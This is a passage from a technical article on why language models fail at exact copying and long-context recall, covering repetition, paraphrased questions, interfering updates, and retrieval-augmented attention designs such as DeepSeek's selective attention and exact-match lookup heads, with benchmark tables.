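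Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, the models with rotated values still copied at least 98 percent of strings on average. At 5,008 letters, just past the point where the remainders repeat, accuracy fell to 0.35 percent for random letters and 25 percent for runs. This abrupt drop is strong evidence that the models used the remainders. Models that rotated queries and keys instead of values, with the same periods, failed on every string of 2,000 letters. When the string was a single repeated letter, these models predicted every letter correctly but never the end marker.

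The researchers chose the periods by hand and trained the models only to copy. They have not yet tested whether value rotation helps a language model or interferes with tasks that depend on the meaning of the values.

### What pretraining does and does not fix

Large language models train on far more varied text than these small models, which might remove some of the limits. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing theory with the behaviour of pretrained models. The theory predicts which tasks a transformer can learn on short inputs and still do on longer ones. Copying should work on longer inputs if all the tokens are distinct, but not if some repeat.

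They also tested retrieval, in which the model had to give the token just before or just after a query token. The theory predicts that this carries over if the query token occurs once or the model must use its first occurrence, but not if it must use the last of several. Whether the model must give the token before or after the query should make no difference.

Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were given strings of 10 to 50 tokens. A version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters was also fine-tuned on inputs of up to 100 tokens, then tested on inputs of 101 to 200.

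| Task | Predicted to carry over? | Pretrained models, up to 50 tokens | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101 to 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve next to the only occurrence | Yes | Better to the right than to the left | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the first of several | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the last of several | No | Poor | Makes errors |
| Copy distinct tokens | Yes | Better forwards than backwards | Perfect |
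| Copy repeated tokens | No | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | Makes errors |

Pretraining therefore overcame the predicted difficulty with repeated tokens, but only for short strings copied forwards. It also created a preference for copying forwards, which Veitsman and colleagues attribute to induction heads being stronger than "anti-induction" heads. An anti-induction head attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that preceded that occurrence, which a previous-token head has already stored at that position. Removing induction heads severely harmed forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, and removing anti-induction heads had the opposite effect.

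Fine-tuning largely removed the difference between directions but not the errors on longer repetitive strings. This is good evidence that the two problems have different causes, although it comes from a single fine-tuned model. The theory is proved only for models with absolute position encodings or none, and only experiments support extending it to RoPE.

The same weakness appeared in longer text. The pretrained models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, but made occasional errors in paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled Latin filler text. Veitsman and colleagues classed a token as ambiguous if it was followed by different tokens at different points in the paragraph. Almost every stretch of errors began at an ambiguous token, and some models then inserted long passages and never returned to the correct point in the text. This fits the induction account, but the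 strength of the evidence depends on how many tokens in the filler text were ambiguous.

### Repetition in logs, tables and code

Nobody appears to have measured how often real documents cause these errors. Counts of repeated pairs are not a good measure, because a longer match or the meaning of the sentence usually determines what comes next. The risk is greatest when a long passage repeats exactly, different text follows each copy, and the meaning does not show which continuation is right.

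Machine-generated text is more likely to meet these conditions than prose. In a server log, hundreds of lines may differ only in their timestamps. If the same eight tokens follow every timestamp, a model that matches only the last eight tokens cannot tell which line it has just finished. A table with the same value in most cells causes a similar problem, because its rows may differ only in their labels. Readings from an idle or saturated sensor can be as uniform as a run of one letter. Program code often repeats whole lines, such as closing brackets or the setup for a series of tests, with small differences in between.

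Some documents mark each place with text such as line numbers or unique identifiers. These markers help only if the model's match reaches back far enough to include one, and the model must also copy them exactly. Veitsman and colleagues gave Llama-3 models a list of changes from Git, a system that records versions of program code, and asked for the identifiers of certain changes. The models listed them almost perfectly in the original order but did worse in reverse order.

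Exact copying can also fail in less repetitive documents. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B to reproduce clauses from contracts, passages from medical papers and pieces of Python code. The models sometimes replaced a word in the middle of a passage with a plausible alternative, and sometimes continued past where they should have stopped.

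In Qwen3-8B, both kinds of error involved small differences in score. When the model copied a token correctly, it usually scored that token far above any alternative. When it substituted a wrong word, the right one usually had the second-highest score, close behind. When it ran on too long, the next token of the source scored only slightly higher than the token that should have ended the passage. Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on that adjusts the scores in such cases, as part of a procedure for copying several tokens at a time. With this procedure, the number of exact copies rose by about 35 percent on average.

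These errors resemble the ones that repetition causes, but the benchmark did not vary repetition, so it cannot show how many came from ambiguous matches. Veitsman and colleagues suggest letting the model call a program to copy long strings without much meaning, such as hashes and DNA sequences.

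## Recall errors when wording differs, similar items compete or the context grows

A model that can finish the pump clause word for word may still fail to answer a question about it. The question may use different words from the clause, the file may contain several similar clauses, or it may contain so much other text that the model makes poor use of what it finds.

### Questions that share no word with the passage

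The pump clause answers the question "Who pays if the equipment arrives behind schedule?" but shares no content words with it, so an attention head has no anchor token to match. The head can find the clause only if its query for "equipment" or "behind schedule" is similar enough to the keys for "pumps" or "late delivery".

Most needle-in-a-haystack tests avoid this difficulty because their questions repeat the needle's wording. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) found that about 91 percent of the question's words in the original test also occurred in the needle. In their own benchmark, *NoLiMa*, only 7 percent did.

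One of its needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version replaces Dresden with the state of Saxony, which adds a second association. The researchers built the haystacks from short extracts of ten books, after removing words similar to the questions' keywords and anything that could count as another answer. They tested 58 question-needle pairs at 26 positions in each of five haystacks.

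The questions are easy in short texts. GPT-4o scored 99.3 percent on texts of up to 1,000 tokens, but 69.7 percent at 32,000. Over the same range, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97.3 to 42.7 percent and Llama 3.1 8B from 76.7 to 14.2 percent. At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models scored less than half their short-text scores.

To find out how much the lack of shared words mattered, Modarressi and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on versions of the questions that did share words with the needle.

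| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the needle's keyword | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| One association | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| One association, with four names to choose from | 98.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Two associations | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Two associations, with four names to choose from | 96.3% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

When the question named the opera house, accuracy did not fall with length. The multiple-choice questions still mentioned only Dresden or Saxony, but they listed four names from the text, including the right one. If the model had guessed at random on the questions it would otherwise have missed, its score for two associations at 32,000 tokens would have risen from 25.9 to about 44 percent. It rose to 87.2 percent, so the model probably used the names to find the right sentence.

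Recall gets worse when a word from the question also appears in an irrelevant sentence. GPT-4o kept at least 85 percent of its short-text score up to 8,000 tokens, but only up to 1,000 tokens once the researchers added an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, such as "Dresden".

Models also did worse when the name came after the landmark, as in "The Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives". Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the keys and values at "Opera House" contain nothing about Yuki, and attending to the landmark does not retrieve the name. Modarressi and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it inside the models.

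Written reasoning raised Llama 3.3 70B's score for two associations only slightly at the longest distance, 32,000 tokens, from 25.9 to 34.3 percent. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 99.9 percent on short texts and 31.1 percent at 32,000 tokens.

### How far a description reaches

Oskin compared recall from descriptions with recall from exact words, using the same planted items. As in the visibility tests, each document contained a seven-digit code and three decoys. The question either repeated the code's anchor word or described what that word referred to, without using any content word from the passage. The last two rows of the table are for 32,000 tokens in Mistral-7B and 128,000 in the Llama models.

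| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens | 95.1% | 88.9% | 98.8% |
| Description, 5,000 tokens | 63.0% | 44.4% | 84.0% |
| Description, 20,000 tokens | not tested | 17.3% | 75.3% |
| Description, longest distance | 7.4% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Exact word, longest distance | 88.9% | 93.8% | 93.9% |

These prompts included an example question and answer. Without it, the two smaller models scored slightly higher at the longest distance, at 11.1 and 16.0 percent.

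The larger model could use descriptions from much further back, but not from 128,000 tokens back. Oskin did not test it between 20,000 and 128,000 tokens, so its limit could be anywhere in that range. The surrounding text also differed between some of the tests, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. The contrast in the last two rows is much more certain, because each model could still use the exact word to find the same kind of passage at the same distance.

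Moving the passage closer did not solve the problem. When Oskin gave the passage a position just beyond the latest 8,000 or so tokens, Mistral-7B answered 24 of 25 questions that used the exact word but only one of 25 that used a description. The failure therefore does not seem to come only from how far rotary encoding rotates the keys. A description probably produces a weaker match, which loses its share of attention sooner as the text grows.

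### Naming the thing first

Having the model name the described thing before giving the code improved recall the most. Recall rose from 9 to 56 of 81 questions (about 69 percent) in Mistral-7B and from 13 to 61 of 81 (about 75 percent) in Llama-3.1-8B. Writing the name first gives the model an exact word to match. Llama gave the right code in all 59 trials in which Oskin supplied a correct name, so most of the remaining errors came from the naming step.

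The models seem to rely mostly on general knowledge to produce the name. Llama-3.1-8B named the thing in 63 of 81 trials when it could access the whole document, and in 53 when it could not access most of the distant text.

This also suggests that the method should fail when a description could fit many things. "The pet that purrs" points to one word, but "Saxony" could point to hundreds of landmarks, and the model cannot guess which one the document mentions. That may be why written reasoning helped much less in NoLiMa. Longer reasoning does not always help more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, named the thing described in 66 of 81 trials but gave the right code in only 43.

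### Similar items that compete

A model can fail to find the right passage even when the question repeats a word from it, if other passages contain the same word. If ten clauses in the contract begin with "The supplier shall indemnify the purchaser", a head that matches only those words splits its attention evenly among them, so the model needs another clue to choose the right one.

Two similar items can be enough to cause recall errors in a very long text. Oskin planted a single code in each of 100 documents of 128,000 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B found it every time. With three codes of the same form in each document, the model gave the right one in 87. At 32,000 tokens, the extra codes lowered its score only from 100 to 98.

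On the public benchmark RULER, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 90 and 100 percent on the benchmark's three single-needle tasks at 128,000 tokens, but 87, 59 and 53 percent on the three tasks with competing keys. Recall at the same length can therefore range from nearly perfect to quite unreliable, depending on what else is in the text.

### Values that change

Outdated information competes with its replacement. A medical record might list a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125. All three numbers follow the same words, so a head that matches those words cannot single out the latest reading. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information disrupts recall of newer information.

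Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each category received between 3 and 400 successive values, interleaved with updates to the others, and the model had to give the last value for every category. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Most of the larger models started with perfect scores. By 400 updates, all the medium-sized models except one were near zero.

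Attention may explain the decline. An old value stays in the KV cache, and *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that every cached entry takes part in every attention computation. As with dilution, the latest value needs a score lead that grows with the logarithm of the number of competitors, which would fit the shape of the decline. Wang and Sun did not measure attention, so this link is only a suggestion.

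Another of their experiments suggests that split attention is not the whole cause. They kept the stream of updates at a fixed length and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, although each had at least 124 outdated values. With all 46, its accuracy dropped below 5 percent. Wang and Sun interpret this as competition for a limited capacity that is separate from input length. The two-category result also shows that a model can pick the latest value from many old ones when it has little else to report.

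With few updates, wrong answers were usually values from just before the last update. With more updates, the models gave values from much earlier in the stream, and eventually words that had never occurred in it. Longer values were also harder to recall. When each value consisted of ten words joined together, every model scored below 40 percent with only 20 updates. Part of this drop is probably ordinary copying error, because a longer value gives the model more chances to write a wrong token.

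Earlier values interfere with recall of later ones more than the reverse. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found this in all 39 models it tested, whereas people usually show the opposite pattern. More than 97 percent of the models' wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty, so a user could not have told them from correct ones. The models' interference pattern could come from the architecture or the training data. A single model seems able to favour both earlier and later items, since Saanum and Schulz found one head that favoured the first copy of a repeated phrase and another that favoured the latest.

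### What reduces interference

Telling models to ignore old values hardly helped. Shortly before the final updates, Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category. At 100 updates, this changed accuracy by less than ten percentage points. Many wrong answers were now values from just before the instruction, as if it had drawn the models' attention there. Asking the models to work out where the answer was didn't help either, even though they correctly said it was at the end.

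The researchers got better results by inserting a fake exchange partway through the stream. It contained a question about the current values and an invented answer from the model, and the remaining updates were then presented as a new task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The method makes the model pay less attention to everything before the break, so it suits cases where the old values no longer matter, but would be a poor choice for a contract in which some early clauses remain in force.

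Among 30 open models, larger models resisted interference significantly better, but those with longer advertised context windows did not. Size and window length together explained only 26 percent of the differences in resistance between models. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, as the reasoning version of a model did no better than the ordinary one in three of four comparisons.

### Position in the context

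In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of the context. This position effect became a standard explanation for failures on long documents, and researchers developed several methods to correct it.

By 2026, the effect was weaker in modern models, according to *DySCO*, which gives Qwen3-8B's strong results on RULER as an example. This evidence is indirect, because a high average score can hide weaker recall from the middle of the context.

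Modarressi and colleagues varied the needle's position. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy on questions with one association still dipped when the needle was in the middle, while accuracy on questions with two fell at every position. They then placed needles only within the last 2,000 tokens and varied the total length of the text. Accuracy on the harder questions hardly varied with position there, but it dropped as the text grew. The needle was the same distance from the question in short and long texts, so neither position nor distance can explain that drop.

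### Length without distraction

Longer texts can also make a model's answers worse even when it has no trouble finding the relevant passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem first, then filler, then the question. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question exactly. With filler that brought the total to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without an error, but its accuracy in solving them dropped by 24.2 percent.

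To rule out distraction, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The table compares accuracy without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Llama-3.1-8B, masked filler | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list of 50 | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
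| Mathematical word problems | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Masked tokens receive no attention, so they cannot reduce the attention given to the facts. They change only the distance between the facts and the question, which alters how far rotary encoding rotates the keys relative to the queries.

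Extra tokens can also lower accuracy without separating the facts from the question. In another test, Du and colleagues kept the facts right next to the question and put up to 30,000 spaces, which the model could attend to, in front of both. Accuracy still fell by as much as 20 percent in Llama and 17 percent in Mistral. "Length alone" therefore covers at least two effects, one from distance and one from the extra visible tokens.

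A difference between the tasks may explain why the masking result seems to conflict with Oskin's finding that Mistral-7B can read a planted code from almost any position inside its trained range. When a model copies a code, each digit it writes helps it find the next. When it adds three numbers without writing them down, it has to look up several facts within a few steps, which may be easier to disrupt. For the same reason, a model that can recite a problem perfectly may still miss some of the facts when solving it.

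Some errors occur even after the model has written down the right fact. In one example, the problem stated that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but then answered that x3 could not be determined because the value of x2 was missing.

Larger commercial models of the time were usually more robust. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any of the four tasks with up to 30,000 spaces, and added the numbers perfectly at every length.

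Du and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by having the model recite the relevant facts, then giving it a new prompt with only those facts and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on word problems from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o gained up to four points on questions from RULER. The model no longer has to search the long text and reason over it at the same time, but it must still find the right facts first, so the method cannot correct a failed match.

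### Raising attention during decoding

*DySCO*, released in February 2026, shows that a model's retrieval heads can keep attending to the right passage even as its answers get worse. In the main diagnostic test, the model had to follow a path from one point to another using a long list of links in its context. Every point on the path had only one outgoing link, so each step required a single lookup. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent.

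At most steps, the right link was still among the 5 percent that received the most attention from the retrieval heads. But the amount of attention on it fell sharply. The researchers therefore used the heads' ranking to raise attention to relevant tokens throughout the model. Before each new token, the method does the following:

1. It runs the model up to its middle layers and averages the attention of a small set of retrieval heads. It also includes some of the average from previous steps, which makes the ranking more stable.
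2. It selects the highest-ranked tokens that together hold 95 or 97.5 percent of this attention, up to a maximum of 8,192.
3. It adds $\ln\beta$ to the scores of the selected tokens in every head, with $\beta$ greater than one, and runs the whole model to produce the next token.

Adding $\ln\beta$ to a score multiplies the token's weight by $\beta$ before the softmax makes the weights add up to one. If the selected tokens originally have a share $s$ of a head's attention, their new share is

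$$s'=\frac{\beta s}{\beta s+1-s}$$

For example, with $\beta=3$, a share of 5 percent becomes 13.6 percent. The selection changes with every token, so the method can follow a chain of facts from one place to the next.

The method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the path task from 19 to 33 percent at 16,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 21 to 33 percent, but Qwen3-8B's only from 1 to 2 percent. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about realistic long documents, Qwen3-8B gained 6.7 points at 128,000 tokens.

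The result depends on which heads make the selection. On the path task at 16,000 tokens, selection by random heads gave 20 percent, hardly better than no adjustment, and keeping the selection fixed after the first step gave 23 percent. Multiplying all scores by the same factor also helped less, and less consistently.

These results are fairly good evidence that weak attention causes some long-context errors, because strengthening it reduces them. Some errors remain, so either weak attention is not the only cause or the retrieval heads do not always select the right tokens. The method needs no training, but it adds about 60 percent to the computation for each generated token. For an input of 128,000 tokens and an output of 8,000, total computation rises by only about 4 to 6 percent, because reading the input takes far more computation than generating the output.

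### Scores of newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models do much better on at least one demanding test, MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. OpenAI's version includes a setting with eight such requests. The scores below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model.

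| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

OpenAI has since released a successor, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November. The September comparison gives no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models, so it does not show whether other laboratories have made similar progress.

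GPT-6 Astra has little trouble picking the right item from eight competing ones in contexts of up to a million tokens. This is much harder than finding a single code by its exact word, which Llama-3.1-8B could already do at 128,000 tokens. However, OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so the model may have worked through the candidates in writing before it answered. The scores therefore do not show whether its attention heads can pick the right item in a single step.

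MRCR is also a weak test of how models handle differences in wording, because its questions can repeat the words of the original request. A model could do very well on it and still miss the pump clause when someone asks who pays for equipment that arrives late.

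## Retrieval memory and copying heads added to the model

As a text grows, full attention takes more computation for each new token, and more unrelated tokens can draw attention away from the relevant ones. But a model needs only about 25 of the file's 20,000 tokens to quote the pump clause. Researchers have looked for ways to find those few tokens with less computation and to copy them more reliably.

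An early example, Memorizing Transformers (2022), stored the keys and values of past text and let each query attend to its nearest neighbours among them. Newer methods differ mainly in how they search:

| Method | How it finds distant text | What the model gets | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective attention | A cheap score for each stored entry | Full attention to the best few entries | Part of the model's own training |
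| Exact lookup | A dictionary of keys | The value stored with the latest identical key | From scratch |
| Word index | Rare words in the question | Stored keys and values of whole sentences | None |
| Copying head | A pointer over all earlier positions | The tokens at those positions | From scratch |

### Selecting a few entries for full attention

The Chinese company DeepSeek uses selective attention in its production models. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models that accept up to a million tokens. In their selective layers, attention works as follows:

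1. The layer merges the keys and values of each small group of neighbouring tokens into one entry.
2. A small component called the indexer scores every entry against the current token.
3. The layer keeps the entries with the highest scores.
4. It runs ordinary attention over those entries and a short window of recent, unmerged tokens.

According to *StreamIndex* (2026), each entry covers four tokens, and the layer keeps 512 or 1,024 entries. The score of entry $s$ for token $t$ is

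$$I(t,s)=\sum_{h=1}^{64}w_{t,h}\,\max(0,\;q_{t,h}\cdot K_s)$$

Each of the indexer's 64 heads has its own query $q_{t,h}$, but they all share one key $K_s$ per entry. The weights $w_{t,h}$ set how much each head counts for the current token. The calculation takes little compute because it uses four-bit numbers and no value vectors.

A million tokens produce 250,000 entries. If the layer keeps 1,024 of them, it attends to entries covering 4,096 tokens, or 0.4 percent of the text. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model uses 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 percent as much cache.

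DeepSeek made selective attention still more efficient in a model it released in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer network in which all but the first two layers use selective attention. Some of these layers compute their own entries and make their own selection. Others reuse an earlier layer's entries but score them with their own queries, and the rest reuse both the entries and the selection. In the upper half of the network, an early indexer also chooses a pool of candidates, and later indexers score only that pool.

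The entries take 890 bytes per token, compared with 128 KiB for the cache of the much smaller Mistral 7B. A million tokens therefore take less than a gigabyte, not counting the recent windows, whose size does not grow with the text. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each generated token by only a quarter.

Merging tokens could make exact copying harder. Hugging Face's article *DeepSeek-V4* describes the merging as a weighted pooling of four tokens, so one entry has to preserve the identity and order of all four. The whole pump clause would occupy only six or seven entries. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the models that copied up to 3,000 random letters almost perfectly in *Copying Under Repetition*, so merging does not seem to prevent exact copying at that length.

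A more serious weakness is that the model cannot attend to an entry the indexer missed. Missed blocks probably also explain why one of the two block-selecting designs that Hu and colleagues compared failed most of its questions at 32,000 tokens.

The search also slows as the text grows, because at least one indexer must score every entry. *StreamIndex* identifies this step, rather than the attention that follows it, as the main obstacle to using the method at a million tokens. Zhang (2026), in *LongCat Recall Sparse Attention*, avoids most of the scan by grouping keys that point in similar directions. The indexer compares the query with the centre of each group, then scores individual keys only in the most promising parts of the index. At about a million tokens, selection runs 4.7 times as fast as in DeepSeek's original method, and selection and attention together run 35.6 times as fast as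 full attention. But the indexer can also miss the right key if it belongs to a group whose centre matches the query poorly.

### Restoring recall to models with sliding windows

A sliding window saves even more work, but the model then can't use distant text unless another component retrieves it. *MATCH* (Ma, Lo and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate retriever for this. The retriever divides the context into 128-token chunks, and a small language model with 22.6 million parameters computes one vector for each chunk. As the main model generates text, the retriever computes a vector for the most recent tokens and finds the 64 most similar chunks. A larger, 568-million-parameter model then compares those chunks with the recent text more closely and keeps the best four or eight.

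The main model's sliding-window layers can attend to these chunks as well as to their normal window. To save memory, the system stores distant chunks as plain text and recomputes their keys and values when needed. The main model also needs some further training to adapt to attending outside its window.

The table shows the percentage of planted facts that a version of Qwen3-8B retrieved. Some of its layers had sliding windows, and the retriever supplied four chunks.

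| Test | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, no retriever | 87.0 | 80.0 | 72.7 | 90.0 | 47.0 |
| One fact, with retriever | 100.0 | 99.7 | 93.0 | 84.7 | 80.7 |
| Several facts, no retriever | 91.9 | 84.1 | 58.0 | 24.4 | 13.6 |
| Several facts, with retriever | 92.4 | 81.5 | 59.7 | 29.0 | 21.0 |

The retriever usually helped the model find a single fact, although it lowered the score at 64,000 tokens. It made much less difference when the model had to find several facts. The gain was largest in Phi-3-mini, which uses sliding-window attention in every layer. Its score for a single fact at 32,000 tokens rose from 3.7 to 75.3 percent.

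The benefit of retrieval depends on which chunks are chosen. On artificial tasks from the LongBench benchmark, a version of Qwen3 with sliding windows in 80 percent of its layers scored 12.7 without the retriever, 26.0 with eight retrieved chunks, and 9.5 with random chunks. Pasting the retrieved text into the prompt, as ordinary retrieval systems do, gave 21.0. Across all LongBench tasks, the model scored 37.0 with the retriever and 36.4 with pasted text. Much of the benefit therefore comes from finding the text rather than from how the model reads it.

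With 90,000 tokens, the method produced the first token of its answer in 5.0 seconds, compared with 15.9 for full attention and 4.6 for sliding windows alone. However, FlexPrefill, a sparse attention method that Ma, Lo and colleagues applied to the standard Qwen3, was better at finding several facts, scoring 66.8 percent at 32,000 tokens and 39.7 percent at 64,000.

One vector per chunk is a coarse way to search for a quotation. If the letter has just begun to quote the pump clause, most of the recent tokens are about something else, and most of the chunk that contains the clause may be too. Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Embedding*, measured how much a single vector can miss in searches of stored conversations and documents. A four-billion-parameter model that used one vector per record scored an average of 62.5 percent across eight benchmarks for finding relevant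 records in its top ten results.

Luo and colleagues then searched all the records for tokens similar to each token of the question. They scored each record by its best matches and combined this score with the original one. This raised the average to 73.8 percent without any training. A simpler method, combining the original score with a standard measure of word overlap, gave 69.7 percent. A few matching tokens can therefore identify a record that a comparison of overall meaning misses.

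### Looking up exact matches in a dictionary

Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, replaces the scan over earlier keys with a single lookup. Each head reduces its query and key to 64 signs by recording only whether each number is positive or negative. The output for position $i$ is then

$$o_i=\begin{cases}v_{\ell}, & \text{where } \ell \text{ is the latest } j<i \text{ with } k_j=q_i\\[2pt] 0, & \text{if no such } j \text{ exists}\end{cases}$$

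The head returns one stored value rather than a mixture, so distant tokens that do not match cannot dilute its attention, however many there are. It returns zeros when nothing matches, so it does not need an attention sink.

Software can keep each head's memory in a dictionary that stores each value under the signs of its key. Each new token requires one lookup and one insertion, and neither slows down as the text grows, as long as the dictionary has enough space. If a key occurs again, its new value replaces the old one. After reading 256,000 tokens, the largest model averaged only 18,000 entries per head. The dictionaries can also be kept in ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on a graphics processor. This speed depends on exact matching, since no comparably fast method can reliably find the most similar key.

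In a small model that Brösamle trained to recall pairs of tokens, two of these heads formed an induction circuit. If a token had appeared in several pairs, the model predicted its most recent partner, whereas softmax models divided the probability among its partners.

In the pump clause, a head that looked up only "the" would still retrieve "purchaser" after "late delivery of the". For the head to retrieve "pumps", the 64 signs would have to depend on more of the preceding words. The match would then fail if changing "supplier" to "vendor" altered even one sign, whereas soft context matching would only give that position less weight. A model with exact lookup therefore has to learn which differences between two contexts should leave the signs unchanged.

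Learning this is difficult because neither taking the signs nor choosing the latest match provides a useful gradient. Brösamle trains with a softer rule that gradually becomes exact. Starting with the most recent key, each position takes a share of the attention that later positions have left over:

$$\text{share}=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(q\cdot k-c)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Training raises the threshold $c$ and then the sharpness $\alpha$. For an exact match, $q\cdot k$ is 64, and a single wrong sign lowers it to 62. With the final values of $c=63$ and $\alpha=10$, an exact match takes over 99.99 percent of the remaining attention, and one wrong sign reduces that to less than 0.01 percent. Training still compares every pair of positions, so the savings apply only when the finished model runs.

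In artificial recall tests, a two-layer model trained on lists of eight pairs recalled lists of 4,096 pairs almost perfectly. Softmax transformers could also store many pairs, but only after training on gradually longer lists. Gated DeltaNet, a fixed-state model, failed when the lists became too long for its memory.

On ordinary text, models with exact lookup needed many more parameters than softmax models to predict equally well. Brösamle trained models of 29 to 834 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu. From 77 million parameters upwards, those with exact lookup predicted text only as well as softmax models with 55 to 57 percent as many parameters.

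At long distances, the exact-lookup models' recall was between that of softmax models and Gated DeltaNet. Brösamle measured surprisal at the second token of repeated rare pairs, first with the earlier occurrences intact and then with random tokens in their place. At the longest distances, the real occurrences lowered surprisal by 2.1 nats in the exact-lookup model and by 0.7 in Gated DeltaNet. At short distances, the exact-lookup model did worse than both others. The test excluded cases in which the first token had since appeared before a different token. This exclusion favors a head that always uses the latest match.

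In long contexts, the exact-lookup model also found a planted number more often than Gated DeltaNet, but less often than the softmax model. However, the filler in this test repeated the same few sentences. After a few repetitions, every key from the filler was already in the dictionaries, so more filler could not change the answer. On harder retrieval tasks, both the exact-lookup model and Gated DeltaNet rarely produced the right answer.

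Brösamle considers the training procedure a first attempt, and there is good evidence that it is part of the problem. About a tenth of the heads in the largest model never found a match. Training the 77-million-parameter model on five times as much text improved its predictions but worsened its recall of rare pairs at every distance. A version that also favoured recent matches, but used ordinary queries and keys, predicted slightly better than softmax. The preference for the latest match therefore does not explain the gap, which probably comes from the signs and the demand for an exact match.

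### Indexing the rare words

Exact lookup can also use words in place of learned keys. Oskin built a retrieval engine of this kind for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B without changing their weights. It stores all distant keys and values in ordinary memory and maintains an index of words above the 15-nat surprisal threshold. It then works as follows:

1. The model reads the document while attending to the latest 8,192 or so tokens, the attention sink and the first 128 tokens of the document. When a token leaves the recent window, the engine stores its keys and values.
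2. When a question arrives, the engine looks up its rare words. It also looks up the 32 rarest words in the last 4,096 tokens of the recent window, at half weight, because the answer may depend on something mentioned there.
3. It ranks the sentences it finds by the total surprisal of the matching words. It then loads their keys and values into a space for 16,384 tokens just beyond the recent window and fills the rest of the space mainly with the most recent distant text.
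4. The model processes the question with this text present and begins to answer. If it writes another rare word, the engine loads the sentences containing that word and re-encodes the question and answer so far.

Oskin's engine stores the original keys and values, whereas MATCH stores text and recomputes them. Storing the keys and values uses more memory, but it lets the model reuse its original encoding of each sentence.

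For both models, the engine found a single planted code in 99 or 100 of 100 documents at lengths of 32,000, 128,000 and one million tokens. With three codes of the same form, it gave the right one in 88 to 100 of 100 documents. Mistral-7B with full attention found none at 128,000 tokens, which is four times the length of its training texts.

To test whether the index was responsible, Oskin removed retrieval and gave the models a recent window as large as all the space the engine used, about 24,600 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, these models found the single code in only 11 of 100 documents, so a larger recent window could not replace the index.

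The RULER benchmark is broader, with 13 tasks. The table shows average scores for each type of task, at 128,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 32,000 for Mistral-7B.

| Type of task (number) | Llama, engine | Llama, full attention | Mistral, engine | Mistral, full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted item (3) | 99.3 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Competing keys (3) | 72.3 | 66.3 | 69.0 | 80.7 |
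| Several values or questions (2) | 93.9 | 82.4 | 91.9 | 96.9 |
| Tracking linked variables (1) | 62.0 | 82.2 | 78.2 | 88.8 |
| Finding the most common words (2) | 38.4 | 37.7 | 31.8 | 53.2 |
| Answering questions about documents (2) | 39.5 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 39.5 |
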